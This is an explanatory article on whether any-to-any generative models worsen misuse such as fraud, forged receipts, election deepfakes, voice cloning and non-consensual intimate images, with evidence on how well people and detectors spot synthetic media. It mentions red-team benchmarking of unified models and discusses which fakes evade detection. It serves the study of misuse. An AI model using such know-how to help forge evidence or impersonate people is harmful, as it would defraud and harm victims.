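# Do any-to-any generative models change the misuse picture beyond text?

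## What is an any-to-any model, and what would count as changing the misuse picture?

An any-to-any model is a generative AI system that can, at least in principle, accept any mix of media and produce any of them. Engineers call each kind of medium, such as text, images, audio or video, a modality. A system that takes a spoken question and returns a picture works across two modalities. A unified multimodal model is a single system that both understands and generates more than one modality. In their survey *Unified Multimodal Understanding and Generation Models*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reserve "any-to-any" for unified models that go beyond text and images to speech, other audio or video.

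Most products are not fully any-to-any. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) described a single neural network that took in any combination of text, audio, image and video but could not produce video. Google's *Introducing Gemini Omni* promised a model that can "create anything from any input", but at launch it produced only video.

People used synthetic media for fraud, impersonation, sexual harassment and forged evidence before any-to-any models existed. The dispute is over whether combining media types in one system, open to anyone with an account, makes those abuses worse or different.

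### How one system produces several media

A language model works on tokens, short chunks of text that each have a number. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, the software picks one, and the cycle repeats. The probability of a whole sequence is the product of those steps:

$$p(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

Researchers call this autoregressive generation, and the tokens don't have to stand for words. In the image scheme Zhao and colleagues describe, an encoder turns a picture into a set of numerical descriptions and replaces each one with the closest entry in a learned codebook, so the picture becomes a list of code numbers. The model learns to generate these lists the same way it generates sentences, and a decoder turns a finished list back into pixels. Much the same method can work for sound.

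Diffusion, the method behind most dedicated image generators, works differently. During training, software adds a little random noise to an image at each of many steps:

$$x_t = \sqrt{1-\beta_t}\,x_{t-1} + \sqrt{\beta_t}\,\epsilon$$

Here $\beta_t$ sets how much noise step $t$ adds, and $\epsilon$ is the noise. The network is given the noisy version and learns to predict $\epsilon$. To make a new image, it starts from pure noise and removes the noise it predicts step by step, guided by the text prompt, so every part of the image sharpens together. As of 2025, Zhao and colleagues rated diffusion ahead on image quality, while autoregressive generation was easier to merge with a language model.

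Hybrids try to combine the two approaches, generating text token by token and images by denoising. *Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?* (2025) separates deep fusion, where one network processes text and images together and diffusion predicts the image, from shallow fusion, where a language model that accepts images passes its internal state through a small connector to a separate diffusion model. *Argus-Unified* (2026) does not count the loosely coupled kind as fully unified. Papers generally use these labels inconsistently. *Cheers* (2026) classifies Show-o, a freely available research model, as a hybrid, *Learning to Generate via Understanding* (2026) classifies it as diffusion, and a results table in *GPT-ImgEval* (Yan, Ye and colleagues, 2025) lists it as autoregressive.

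There is no sharp line between shallow fusion and a much more ordinary arrangement, in which a chatbot writes a text prompt and sends it to a separate image or voice generator. ChatGPT worked this way with OpenAI's image model DALL·E 3. The generator receives only the prompt, so details of the conversation that the language model leaves out cannot affect the image. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) announced a replacement image generator "embedded natively" in GPT-4o. It could take a user's photographs as input, alter them, follow detailed instructions and put legible text into an image.

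Users often cannot tell which arrangement they have, because the chat window looks the same either way and companies keep the designs secret. Specialists have trouble too. OpenAI described GPT-4o's image generation as autoregressive. Yan and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish autoregressive images from diffusion images, and it consistently labelled GPT-4o's output as diffusion. They concluded that an autoregressive model was probably feeding a diffusion component that produced the final picture. *VTBench* (2025) suggests the opposite, based on the model's behaviour. When asked to copy unreadable text exactly, GPT-4o tended to "restore" it into coherent language, as one would expect if a language model were drawing the letters.

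OpenAI's own account makes the distinction even less clear. The addendum that calls the generator native also describes a chat model that can decline to trigger it, and a filter that acts after a call to the image generation "tool". OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for the later ChatGPT Images 2.0 likewise describes requests passing to an image generation model behind the chat. Architecture is therefore a poor way to sort misuse cases. A victim or reporter who sees only the finished clip cannot tell how the system was designed, and usually cannot name the product either. Sorting by what one person can get done in one conversation works better, because that is easier to observe and matters more.

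### The tools that came before

Judging whether any-to-any models change the misuse picture requires a baseline, which has two parts. The first is that text-only chatbots could already write phishing emails, scam scripts and propaganda well. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis by more than 100 experts with nominees from over 30 countries, cites an experiment with 8,221 participants that used no pictures or voice. AI-written propaganda shifted agreement by 21.2 percentage points, compared with 23 for real covert propaganda written by people.

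The other part is a collection of single-purpose media tools. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) traces digitally altered intimate images from Photoshop to face-swapping software; by 2020 a single bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced over 100,000 sexualised images of women. Voice cloning and face animation matured separately. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) recounts the fraud against the engineering firm Arup in January 2024, seven months before OpenAI published its GPT-4o system card. A video conference with AI-generated participants led to the authorisation of $25 million in transfers.

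A fake nude or a cloned voice that someone makes with a 2026 model does not, on its own, show that the model changed anything, because the same person might have made it without that model.

### Marginal risk and three tests

Marginal risk is the harm a technology adds beyond what was already possible with existing tools. The idea entered this debate through an argument about open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises a policy brief that urged people to judge such models relative to closed models or pre-existing technologies, instead of listing every possible misuse.

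Kapoor and colleagues turned the advice into a six-step procedure, borrowing from threat modelling in computer security. An analyst names the threat and the likely attackers, describes the risk that exists without the new model, describes the existing defences, presents evidence of what the model adds, asks how hard the added risk would be to defend against, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. The researchers checked seven earlier misuse studies against these steps and found six incomplete. In their own assessments, they judged the marginal risk of open models low for automated searches for software vulnerabilities but considerable for intimate images. People could tune an open model to depict a specific person, a non-expert could then use it far more easily than Photoshop, and it would run on a laptop or a phone.

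The result depends heavily on the baseline. OpenAI also uses the term "marginal risks" in its 2025 addendum, but it mainly compares the new model with its own earlier image models. A new generator can add a great deal of risk compared with its maker's last product but very little compared with what anyone could already download. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the framework covers only threats somebody has thought of and offers no way to weigh added harm against added benefit.

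For any-to-any models, marginal risk comes down to three tests.

Under the cost test, a model changes the misuse picture if it reduces the money, time or skill needed for a known abuse. Expense fraud is a good candidate. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2026) cites reporting from 2025 on a rise in AI-generated receipts with logos, itemised lines and signs of wear. People who knew Photoshop could already forge receipts, but few would bother for a small claim. The reduction matters only where those requirements were holding people back, so a free voice clone makes less difference to a scammer whose main difficulty is finding victims or moving the money.

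A model meets the novelty test if it makes a new abuse possible. The test is hard to meet because a patient person with a face-swap program, a voice cloner and a chatbot could already produce most of what a single model now does. An abuse counts as new if it depends on combining media at a speed or in a form that a person switching between tools could not manage.

The defence test is whether the model weakens a protection that used to work. People recognise a relative by voice, an accountant glances at a receipt, and a suspicious employee asks the caller to turn the camera on. People often rely on these checks, though none is a formal security system. The test only applies if the protection worked before. If a company will release millions after one video call, its payment procedure was already weak and is partly to blame for the loss.

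### Two positions

One side holds that more realistic output and easier access to tools have transformed deception. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* argues that the move to diffusion models removed flaws that investigators once relied on to spot fakes, and made real-time voice cloning and single-image face animation possible on consumer hardware. Bengio and colleagues note that many of the tools are free or nearly free, need no expertise, and allow anonymous use. *The Generative AI Paradox* goes furthest, arguing that when forged documents become cheap and abundant, institutions gradually come to suspect everything, which burdens honest people and lets dishonest ones dismiss real proof because it "could be fake". On this view, the damage comes from losing the assumption that forgery takes effort, and doesn't depend on any single fake being exceptionally good.

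The other side holds that persuasion, distribution and weak procedures matter more than the quality of the media. Its best-known evidence is *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, a review of the 2024 elections that the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in December 2024. They went through every case in a database kept by the magazine WIRED and found no deceptive intent in 39 of the 78. Venezuelan journalists, for instance, had used AI avatars to avoid government retribution. For the 39 deceptive cases, they estimated that hiring Photoshop experts, video editors or voice actors to make the same content would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars in each case. The News Literacy Project, a nonprofit, also found cheap fakes, meaning crude edits made without AI, seven times as often as AI-generated content in the US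 election.

Their explanation is that getting falsehoods in front of people has always been harder than generating them, and changing minds is harder still, because most political misinformation reaches people who already agree with it. The security writer Bruce Schneier agreed in *Deepfakes and the 2024 US Election*, adding that people share such material as social signalling. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) accepts that deceptive deepfakes were scarcer than expected but disputes the reason. It finds that influencers and political consultants kept their use of AI obvious or flattering to avoid legal and reputational trouble.

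The review holds up well as history but less well as a forecast. It predates GPT-4o's native image generation by three months. It also covers less than its reputation suggests. Kapoor and Narayanan set aside four financial scams in the database, noting that more sophisticated video could make a scam more convincing. They also named intimate images and the liar's dividend (the benefit a liar gains when people can dismiss genuine recordings as fakes) as real dangers outside their subject. Their cost estimate doesn't apply well to other kinds of misuse, because a few hundred dollars is trivial for a political campaign but a lot for a schoolboy who wants a fake nude of a classmate. The restraint that *Generative Propaganda* describes doesn't apply to an anonymous fraudster either, since he has no reputation to protect.

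Kapoor and Narayanan also co-wrote the 2024 framework paper, which found considerable marginal risk in intimate images. The two findings are consistent because the abuses work differently. An election fake has to reach and move a large audience, while a fraud needs only one employee to believe it for ten minutes, and a sexual image can do harm even when everyone knows it is fake. Much of the disagreement between the two positions seems to arise because people have different abuses in mind.

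### What each kind of evidence can show

Police forces, consumer agencies and similar bodies tally complaints from victims. These tallies record real losses, often including the amount. But they rely on victims' descriptions, and someone defrauded over the phone rarely knows whether software generated the voice. Complaint tallies are therefore better for estimating the size of a type of fraud than for determining AI's role in it.

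The two main incident databases are both built from news reports. Editors at the AI Incident Database group submitted reports into incidents, while the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, relies on automated processing of news articles. These databases are good evidence that something has happened at least once, but their counts are less reliable. For example, the OECD monitor's entry *Dramatic Surge in Deepfake AI Harms in 2025* describes no particular event, yet it counts the same as a documented fraud. Its source is an article about deepfakes in general. An AI-written summary repeats a figure of nearly 900% growth, and an AI-written rationale classifies the entry as an "AI Incident".

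News coverage is skewed toward famous victims, large sums and whatever editors currently find novel. A rise in recorded incidents may reflect more abuse, more reporters looking for it, or both. Even careful trackers make mistakes and miss incidents. Kapoor and Narayanan found that WIRED's database had marked a video with a hired stage actor as AI-generated. A similar list from the German Marshall Fund, a think tank, had 133 entries to WIRED's 78, partly because it began collecting in September 2023.

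Surveys can estimate how common misuse is, which a news archive cannot. In a survey of over 16,000 people in ten countries that Bengio and colleagues cite, 2.2% said someone had generated intimate images of them without their consent. But the survey misses people who do not know that such images of them exist. It also cannot distinguish images made with a chatbot from those made with a dedicated "nudify" app, because the people pictured rarely learn which was used.

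Laboratory tests have the opposite strengths. For example, *UniSAFE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) put thousands of risky requests to unified models and calculated the attack success rate, the share of requests that yielded output judged harmful. This rate measures what a determined user could get from a named model under known conditions. It doesn't show how many users try, or whether anyone outside the laboratory is hurt.

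The 2026 safety report finds little of the evidence needed to assess marginal risk. Bengio and colleagues write that most evidence on harm from fake content comes from incident databases such as these two, with little systematic measurement or study of whole populations. Embarrassment and fear of further harm keep individuals and institutions from reporting fraud. Experts have reached little consensus on how common AI-enabled extortion and sabotage are, or how much AI-generated child sexual abuse material circulates in schools. The monthly count of content-generation incidents in the OECD monitor has risen significantly since 2021, but the report concludes that the lack of systematic data makes it difficult to assess how much AI increases risk overall. The report came out in February 2026, two months before ChatGPT Images 2.0, so its figures describe an earlier generation of tools.

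## What can a model that reasons across media do that separate tools could not?

Separate tools can produce a talking video in stages, without an any-to-any model. *Deepfakes leveled up in 2025*, by the computer scientist Siwei Lyu (2026), describes the usual routine, in which a language model such as ChatGPT drafts a script and a video generator turns it into a polished clip within minutes. AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, can run the whole sequence. The user then has one conversation and doesn't have to learn any of the tools, as with an any-to-any model, so this convenience alone doesn't set any-to-any models apart.

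A chain of tools loses information at each handover. For example, if an image generator receives only a written prompt, no description can specify one person's face. A more integrated system can give the generator the photograph itself, or the previous version of the picture. Most of the abilities that set the newest models apart come from removing a handover like this, or from adding a reasoning stage before generating the image.

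### What the current systems take in and produce

ChatGPT Images 2.0, which OpenAI released in April 2026, takes text and images as input and produces images. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes an optional thinking mode that reasons about the request, can search the web, and can return several images per prompt. Images 2.5 followed in September with faster generation and more precise editing.

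Google's Gemini Omni Flash, released in May 2026, was only partly any-to-any. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026) lists text, images, audio and video as inputs, and video with audio as the only output. At launch, however, Google accepted only voice references as audio input. It promised other kinds of audio input, along with image and audio output, for later.

Six months later, Google had delivered little of this. Google's developer guide to version 1.1, *Generate and edit videos with Gemini Omni Flash*, rules out audio uploads, and the model ignores the sound in a reference video. Version 1.2 came out on November 5. It takes text, images and video as input and produces text and video with sound, according to TrustList's *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (2026), a software directory entry drawn from Google's documentation. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, a list from November, still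 has separate models for images and speech.

Google splits the work in a similar way across the Gemini 4 family. It describes Gemini 4 Argon, released in October, as a model for coding, agents, maths and science, while Gemini 4 Live, released on December 2, handles spoken conversation. AlternativeTo's *Google launches Gemini 4 Live with faster voice, translation, and visual capabilities* (2026) mentions "real-time visual responses", but TrustList's *Gemini 4 Live* (2026), which follows Google's model card, lists only audio and text as outputs. The phrase probably refers to spoken answers about the camera's video.

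| System | Takes in | Produces |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Images 2.0 and 2.5 (April and September 2026) | Text, images | Images |
| Gemini Omni Flash at launch (May 2026) | Text, images, video, voice references | Video with sound |
| Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash for developers (November 2026) | Text, images, video | Video with sound, text |
| Gemini 4 Live (December 2026) | Text, images, video, audio | Speech, text |

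### Legible text, sums that add up and facts from the web

Lettering is hard for an image generator because a small error can make a letter unreadable or turn it into a different one, while a slightly wrong leaf still looks like a leaf. OpenAI lists dense text among the advances in Images 2.0. The Decoder's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 is a breakthrough that could fundamentally reshape graphic generation* reports gains in small text, interface elements and non-Latin scripts.

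Older tools could already do much of this. Imagen 4, a single-purpose diffusion generator, had better spelling and typography than its predecessors, according to Google DeepMind's *Imagen 4 Model Card* (2025), and anyone can add words to a picture in an image editor. Legible text therefore meets the cost test but not the novelty test. It also meets the defence test in a narrow sense, because nonsense lettering used to be an easy sign that software had generated an image. But that sign depended on a weakness in the generators and didn't help detect forgeries made in Photoshop.

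Making the words and numbers agree with each other is a separate problem. Take an invented receipt with three items, priced at 18.50, 24.00 and 41.50, and sales tax of 8%. The correct figures are:

$$18.50 + 24.00 + 41.50 = 84.00$$
$$84.00 \times 0.08 = 6.72$$
$$84.00 + 6.72 = 90.72$$

A generator that only imitates the look of receipts has learned that the total sits at the bottom, has two decimal places and is larger than any single item, but many wrong numbers also fit that description. Even if the generator narrows the total to between 85.00 and 99.99, only one of the 1,500 possible amounts is right, and 90.72 looks as plausible as 91.27. Its chance of being right isn't necessarily 1 in 1,500, because a real generator doesn't pick every amount equally often.

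Diffusion makes the sum even harder, because the whole image sharpens at once and there is no natural point at which the items are final but the total can still change. A generator that draws piece by piece could take the finished items into account, but it would have to add them without writing down any intermediate steps.

A system that calculates before it draws works out every figure in the three lines above as text. The image generator then only has to copy 90.72, which is much easier. It can still draw a 7 that looks like a 1, so a correct image requires both accurate arithmetic and legible lettering.

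Edits can make a receipt's figures inconsistent again. Suppose the user asks the model to change the 24.00 to 25.00 and leave everything else alone. If the model follows that instruction literally, the receipt no longer adds up, since the tax should now be 6.80 and the total 91.80. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) advertises a model that is better at editing only what the user asked for. People want that when editing a portrait, but it can cause errors in a column of figures unless the model also works out which numbers depend on the one that changed.

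An image model may also do some of its reasoning inside the picture. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes a test of cyber and biological capabilities in which the model had to draw its working in a scratchpad beside a final answer, and OpenAI graded only the answer. OpenAI reported that the models stayed below its "High" thresholds but did not publish scores, so the test doesn't show how well reasoning inside a picture works for something like a receipt.

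A model that makes the figures on a fake receipt add up meets the cost test, since the user no longer has to do the sum or notice that it is wrong. It fails the novelty test outright, because people could always make perfect receipts with a spreadsheet and a printed template. The case that it meets the defence test is weak. Checking the sum could catch a careless AI fake, but not a forger with a calculator, and a correct sum was never evidence of a purchase.

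Thinking mode can also search the web for facts before it draws and use what it finds to plan the picture. The results are uneven. In *Hands-on with ChatGPT's powerful new image engine*, the journalist Ina Fried asked for a mock newspaper based on the latest headlines from the news site Axios. The first version used old articles. The second had the right stories but looked more like a mock-up than a finished paper.

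A person with a browser could always do this research, and a chatbot with web search can write its findings into a prompt for a separate generator. Built-in web lookup saves effort, so it meets the cost test, though Fried also found that the added reasoning can slow image generation, and OpenAI reserves thinking mode for paying users. Web lookup could also weaken a defence, because a forger who would have used a company's old logo or a closed branch address might now get both right. This matters only if the recipient would have checked such details.

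### Keeping a likeness, combining photographs and editing by conversation

To keep a person recognisable, a model has to work from the photograph at every step instead of from a description of it. OpenAI says that Images 2.5 carries more of a subject's distinctive features into new settings and styles, and that repeated edits no longer degrade the picture. Android Authority's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 can generate and edit your AI slop poster* (2026) describes this as editing a photo "without turning you into someone else".

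This was a gradual improvement. Nine months earlier, OpenAI's *The new ChatGPT Images is here* (2025) had already promised precise edits that kept details intact. Even before that, face-swapping programs and tuned open-weight models could reproduce a particular face. Reproducing a likeness is therefore not a new ability, but it is the clearest case of an image model making something easier. Someone who once had to collect photographs and run a training procedure can now upload a picture and type a sentence, provided the company's filters allow the request. That is a large change where lack of skill held people back, as with the intimate images that Kapoor and colleagues judged a considerable marginal risk.

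Users have finer control when they can supply several reference images. In Omni's developer interface, the user marks each upload as the first frame, the last frame or a reference. The model then builds a scene in which, for example, the woman from one picture holds the object from another. Version 1.2 accepts up to six references. An image model in the Nano Banana line accepts up to 14 pictures in one prompt, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image (Nano Banana 2)*.

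Photoshop users could already combine photographs by slowly cutting and pasting, but the newer systems also interpret what the photographs show. When Fried uploaded pictures of herself playing softball and her child playing soccer, ChatGPT turned them into trading cards and filled in the names, positions and team logos from the uniforms. With separate tools, a person would have had to read the uniforms and type in the details. This kind of reasoning has limits. According to Google's guide to Omni 1.1, the model does not support referencing or reasoning across multiple videos.

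Combining references meets the cost test, and consistent sets of images may also meet the defence test. The Decoder reports that thinking mode can make up to eight images from one prompt, with characters and objects that are meant to stay the same throughout. Someone who doubts a photograph might naturally ask for another from a different angle. Forgers using earlier generators found it difficult to supply one, because a second image tended to show a slightly different person or room. This gave modest protection, but only to people who thought to ask.

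Editing by conversation works because the system keeps the previous result and applies the next instruction to it. In older chains of separate tools, the chatbot responded to a request for a small change by writing a new prompt, and the image generator drew a new picture with unrelated differences. Oberoi (2026), in *Google announces Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*, reports that the new version makes changes turn by turn without starting from scratch. Google recommends this for adapting a video to different audiences, and a fraudster could want it for adapting one to different targets. However, in May, Google DeepMind listed complete consistency throughout edits as a remaining challenge for Omni.

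The Next Web's *Google launches Gemini Omni Flash, a conversational video-generation model* (2026) asked whether conversational editing from mixed inputs was a new product category or a tighter integration of existing abilities. For misuse, the second description fits better, because professional editors already had all of these abilities. Conversational editing makes them easier to use but adds no new ones.

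The saving is mostly in skill and time, since prices have moved in both directions and are so low that they rarely decide whether someone attempts a fraud. The Decoder lists a high-quality square image at $0.211 with the model behind Images 2.0, up from $0.133 with its predecessor, although larger formats became cheaper. For video, *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (Nangia, 2026) announced a 30% price cut, and TrustList puts ten seconds at 720p at about $0.70.

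### Sound and picture generated together

In a chain of separate tools, one makes the voice, another makes the face and a third adjusts the mouth to fit the words. A model that generates sound and video together can match lips to speech without the third tool. Omni did this from the start, and Oberoi reports more natural dialogue and proper lip-syncing in version 1.2. Google's Veo, a dedicated video generator, also produces video with audio, so this doesn't require an any-to-any model. Generating sound and video together meets the cost test for scenes with invented people.

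A chain of separate tools can do more than Omni to impersonate a real person. According to Google DeepMind's model card, Omni can change people's speech in a video, but the company is restricting that ability for now. To make an avatar, users must record themselves saying a series of numbers. In version 1.1, developers cannot edit voices or add dialogue to an uploaded clip of somebody talking. A separate voice cloner has no such limits unless its maker adds them, and Lyu writes that a few seconds of audio are enough for a convincing clone.

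So an impostor who wants to fake a video of a particular manager speaking in that manager's own voice still has good reason to chain the older tools together. But the obstacle is Google's policy, and Google has said it is working out how to release speech editing responsibly. A later version could remove the older tools' advantage without any technical advance.

Omni's clips are also short. Google capped them at ten seconds at launch, which The Next Web called a deployment decision rather than a limit of the model. Version 1.2 generates up to 15 seconds at a time, and users can extend a clip to 30 seconds, which is long enough for a voicemail-style video message but not for a meeting.

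### Live conversation and synthetic performers

Live spoken response comes closest to passing the novelty test. The older method used three programs in sequence: one transcribed the caller's speech, a language model wrote a reply, and a third read it aloud. Each had to wait for the one before it, and the transcript lost the caller's tone of voice. A model that processes sound directly can begin answering sooner. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Live With Faster Voice Responses and Live Translation* (Levytam, 2026) reports that Gemini 4 Live starts speaking after 0.39 seconds in Google's tests. AlternativeTo gives the delay for its predecessor, Gemini 3.8 Live, as more than one second. *Introducing Gemini 4 Live and Gemini 4 Live Translate* (Li and Crew, 2026) advertises more than 2,000 voices, and AlternativeTo also lists custom voice replication.

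Nobody switching between tools by hand could answer in 0.39 seconds. A human impostor using a voice changer can, but only in one conversation at a time, while software can hold many at once. Live response easily meets the cost test because it removes the need for a person on the line. It arguably meets the novelty test too, if the abuse consists of many simultaneous conversations that each adapt to the listener.

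The objection is that an automated chain of separate tools could already do this with longer pauses. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Flash live preview* also documents a model from December 2025 that already took in audio, video and text and answered in speech. The abuse is new mainly because it is automated, and combining the media in one model makes it smoother.

A delay after every sentence can reveal that a phone caller is a machine, and shorter delays weaken that clue. Asking a video caller "What am I holding up?" is a good test against a recording, but a model that sees the video feed can answer.

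In January 2026, Lyu predicted that the next step would be synthetic performers who react to people in real time. He expected fully synthetic video-call participants whose faces, voices and mannerisms adapt instantly, and scammers who use responsive avatars instead of fixed videos. Lyu studies deepfakes and his laboratory builds detection tools, but the article cited no working system of this kind.

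By early December 2026, Google's products had the parts of such a performer but had not combined them. Gemini 4 Live processes live audio and video and replies in under half a second, but it doesn't generate a face. Omni can generate a face and a voice together, but only as a finished clip, and longer or higher-resolution clips take more time to generate, according to Google's guide. Neither model can appear in a video call as a person who responds live.

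Specialised software may be closer than any-to-any models to producing Lyu's performer, since linking the face animation that already runs on consumer hardware to a live voice model would produce something near it. His forecast could therefore come true without any-to-any models contributing much. Either way, such a performer would make video calls a weaker check on identity, because people trust a live call partly on the assumption that a fake face cannot answer an unexpected question.

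## Can people or software still tell synthetic media from real recordings?

Most experiments find that people are bad at telling synthetic media from real recordings, though some researchers overstate how bad. People do worse with output from the newest generators than with older fakes. Detection software that does well in laboratory tests often fails on media from outside the lab.

### A coin toss that leans towards trust

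The best-known experiment comes from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. In *As Good As A Coin Toss*, Cooke, Edwards and colleagues (2024) asked 1,276 people to label images, audio clips, silent videos and videos with sound as authentic or synthetic. The survey imitated a social media feed, and all the fakes came from publicly available tools. Participants were right 51.2% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. They did worst on images (49.4%) and best on videos with sound (54.5%).

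The average accuracy doesn't show that people tended to judge items real whether or not they were. The full paper, *As Good as a Coin Toss*, reports 64.6% accuracy on authentic items but only 38.8% on items with synthetic content. People therefore judged about 61% of the synthetic items to be real, nearly the same share as for the authentic ones.

The study used old fakes. It first appeared in March 2024, before GPT-4o, and its most convincing clip with sound was a face swap posted on YouTube in April 2022, according to CSIS's *Crossing the Deepfake Rubicon*.

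Participants judged the same videos more accurately with sound (55.9%) than without it (50.7%), and Bengio and colleagues also report that combined video, audio and text seems easier to detect than text or audio alone. Participants did worse when a synthetic picture accompanied genuine audio (43.4%) than when both were synthetic (49%). When a system generates both picture and sound, as an any-to-any model can, the audience has two chances to notice a mistake, rather than the one they have with a face swap over a real recording. But the clips are too old to show whether this still holds for models such as Omni that generate the two together.

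Studies also disagree about which images are hardest to judge. Cooke and colleagues found that human faces were the hardest. But in Microsoft's *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, more than 12,500 people were right 62% of the time and did best on human portraits.

### Two questions about a cloned voice

In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) tested voice clones made with ElevenLabs, the commercial service used to make a fake robocall in President Biden's voice in January 2024. They cloned the voices of 220 speakers from two recordings each and divided 604 listeners between two tasks.

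In the identity task, listeners heard two clips with different words and decided whether the same person was speaking. The researchers did not tell them that some voices might be synthetic. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, listeners answered "same person" about 80% of the time.

In the other task, which tested naturalness, listeners heard one clip at a time and decided whether it was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified about 60% of the clones and 67% of the real voices.

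The identity task measures whether a voice resembles a particular person's, and the naturalness task measures whether people can hear that it was generated. A mother might think a voice sounds just like her son's and still notice something mechanical about it. A scammer posing as a relative mainly needs the resemblance, unless the target starts to suspect that software generated the voice.

Random answers would produce 50% in either task, but that baseline is useful only for naturalness. In the identity task, 80% is how often listeners accepted the clone as the same person, so it should be compared with the rates for real voices. The typical listener answered "same person" every time for two real clips of one speaker and 11% of the time for two different people with similar voices. The clones' rate was much closer to the rate for the same speaker. The listeners did not know the speakers,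 however, and a close relative might be harder to fool.

### What changes with current generators

*DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) tested seven recent video generators, including Google's Veo 3.1 and Kling 3.0. An estimated 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, watched muted five-second clips of a person speaking. They caught 52.6% of the new fakes, compared with 74.5% and 69.8% in two collections made mostly with older face-swapping and face-animation methods. Their accuracy on real clips hardly varied. The same people judged old and new fakes in one session, so this is good evidence that people's ability to spot fakes, which used to protect them fairly well, now protects them less.

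The paper's subtitle, "We Cannot Tell Fake From Real Anymore", is too strong. Volunteers labeled 52.6% of the fake clips as fake but only 24% of the real ones, so they could still tell the two apart to some extent. The subtitle does fit the clips that the open-weight model LTX 2.3 made by animating the first frame of a real video. People labeled 25.2% of those as fake, nearly the same rate as for real footage.

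In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) collected 200 real photographs of the kind people submit in disputes, such as damaged goods and receipts, and had six generators imitate each one. The 136 lay participants told real from fake correctly 64.8% of the time. They recognized 93% of the images from Alibaba's Qwen-Image-Plus as fake, but only 52.5% from OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 and 48.5% from Google's Gemini-3-Pro-Image. They recognized 51% from Flux-2-Max, a diffusion model, so a convincing fake photograph doesn't require an any-to-any model. Participants also mistook 51.3% of the real receipts for fakes.

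In a recent online game, people caught fake voices almost as often as players did in 2021, but they were worse at recognizing real speech. Müller and Choong (2026) ran the game for *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, with 1,768 people judging real clips and fakes from 138 voice systems. Players caught 71.2% of the fakes, against 72.9% in a similar game in 2021. That average includes many older systems, and players caught only 61.3% of the fakes from commercial services. Accuracy on real speech fell more, from 72.7% to 64.1%. Müller and Choong conclude that people increasingly distrust genuine recordings. That is plausible, but some of the real clips came from collections that did not exist in 2021, so part of the drop may be due to the change in clips.

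The table shows how often people in each experiment judged fake items to be fake, and how often they judged real items to be fake. If they couldn't tell the difference at all, the two figures in each row would be equal.

| Test material | Fakes called fake | Real items called fake |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed media, tools from before March 2024 | 38.8% | 35.4% |
| ElevenLabs voice clones | 60.8% | 32.6% |
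| 138 voice systems | 71.2% | 35.9% |
| Evidence photographs, six generators | 65.4% | 35.8% |
| Evidence photographs, Gemini-3-Pro-Image only | 48.5% | 35.8% |
| Muted video, seven generators | 52.6% | 24.0% |

Training helps modestly at best. Müller and Choong's players, who learned the right answer after every clip, improved their accuracy from 67% in their first five rounds to 71% after fifteen. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to synthetic voices but did not improve their judgements.

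### Calm listeners and frightened ones

Most participants in these experiments knew to expect fakes, and nothing bad happened if they missed one. A parent who hears a cloned voice of their daughter crying and asking for bail money has no such warning and could lose the money. Barrington and colleagues expect people to be easier to fool when they aren't concentrating on the voice. Their identity task is closer to a real call because nobody had mentioned AI to the participants.

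Some indirect evidence supports this. Cooke and colleagues' participants did worse on audio and video than people in most earlier studies, and the researchers suspect the feed-like setting was responsible. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), 22 participants heard the opening 10 to 15 seconds of scam calls and scored below chance. But they too were under no pressure, and the synthetic voices were not clones of anyone.

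Someone on a real call can also ask questions, which isn't possible with a test clip. Barrington and colleagues found that people judged longer and unscripted clips more accurately, and they suggest asking a suspicious caller open-ended questions to keep them talking. This helps less against a live voice model that can answer them. Hanging up and calling back on a known number works better because it doesn't depend on the listener recognizing a fake voice.

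People under pressure probably do worse than the laboratory figures suggest, but none of these experiments measured that. Taking more time may not be enough to help. In Tan and colleagues' data, the fastest fifth of answers were 72% accurate and the slowest fifth were 60.6% accurate, probably because people spent longest on the images they couldn't work out.

### How detection software works, and why it fails

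A detector is usually a model that has learned from thousands of examples labelled real or fake. It gives each new file a score, and the operator chooses a threshold above which the file counts as fake. A low threshold catches more fakes but also flags more genuine files. To compare detectors without picking a threshold, researchers use the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen fake scores higher than a randomly chosen real item:

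$$\text{AUC} = P(s_{\text{fake}} > s_{\text{real}})$$

A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5.

Liu, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Perception Gap*, sort video detectors by the evidence they use. Some look for faint pixel patterns that generators leave behind when they enlarge or denoise an image. Others take a general-purpose vision model and train a small classifier on top of it, or look for unnatural changes from one frame to the next. The newest kind uses a vision-language model, which can explain its verdict in words. (Watermark detectors are different, since they look for a signal that the generator's maker added on purpose.)

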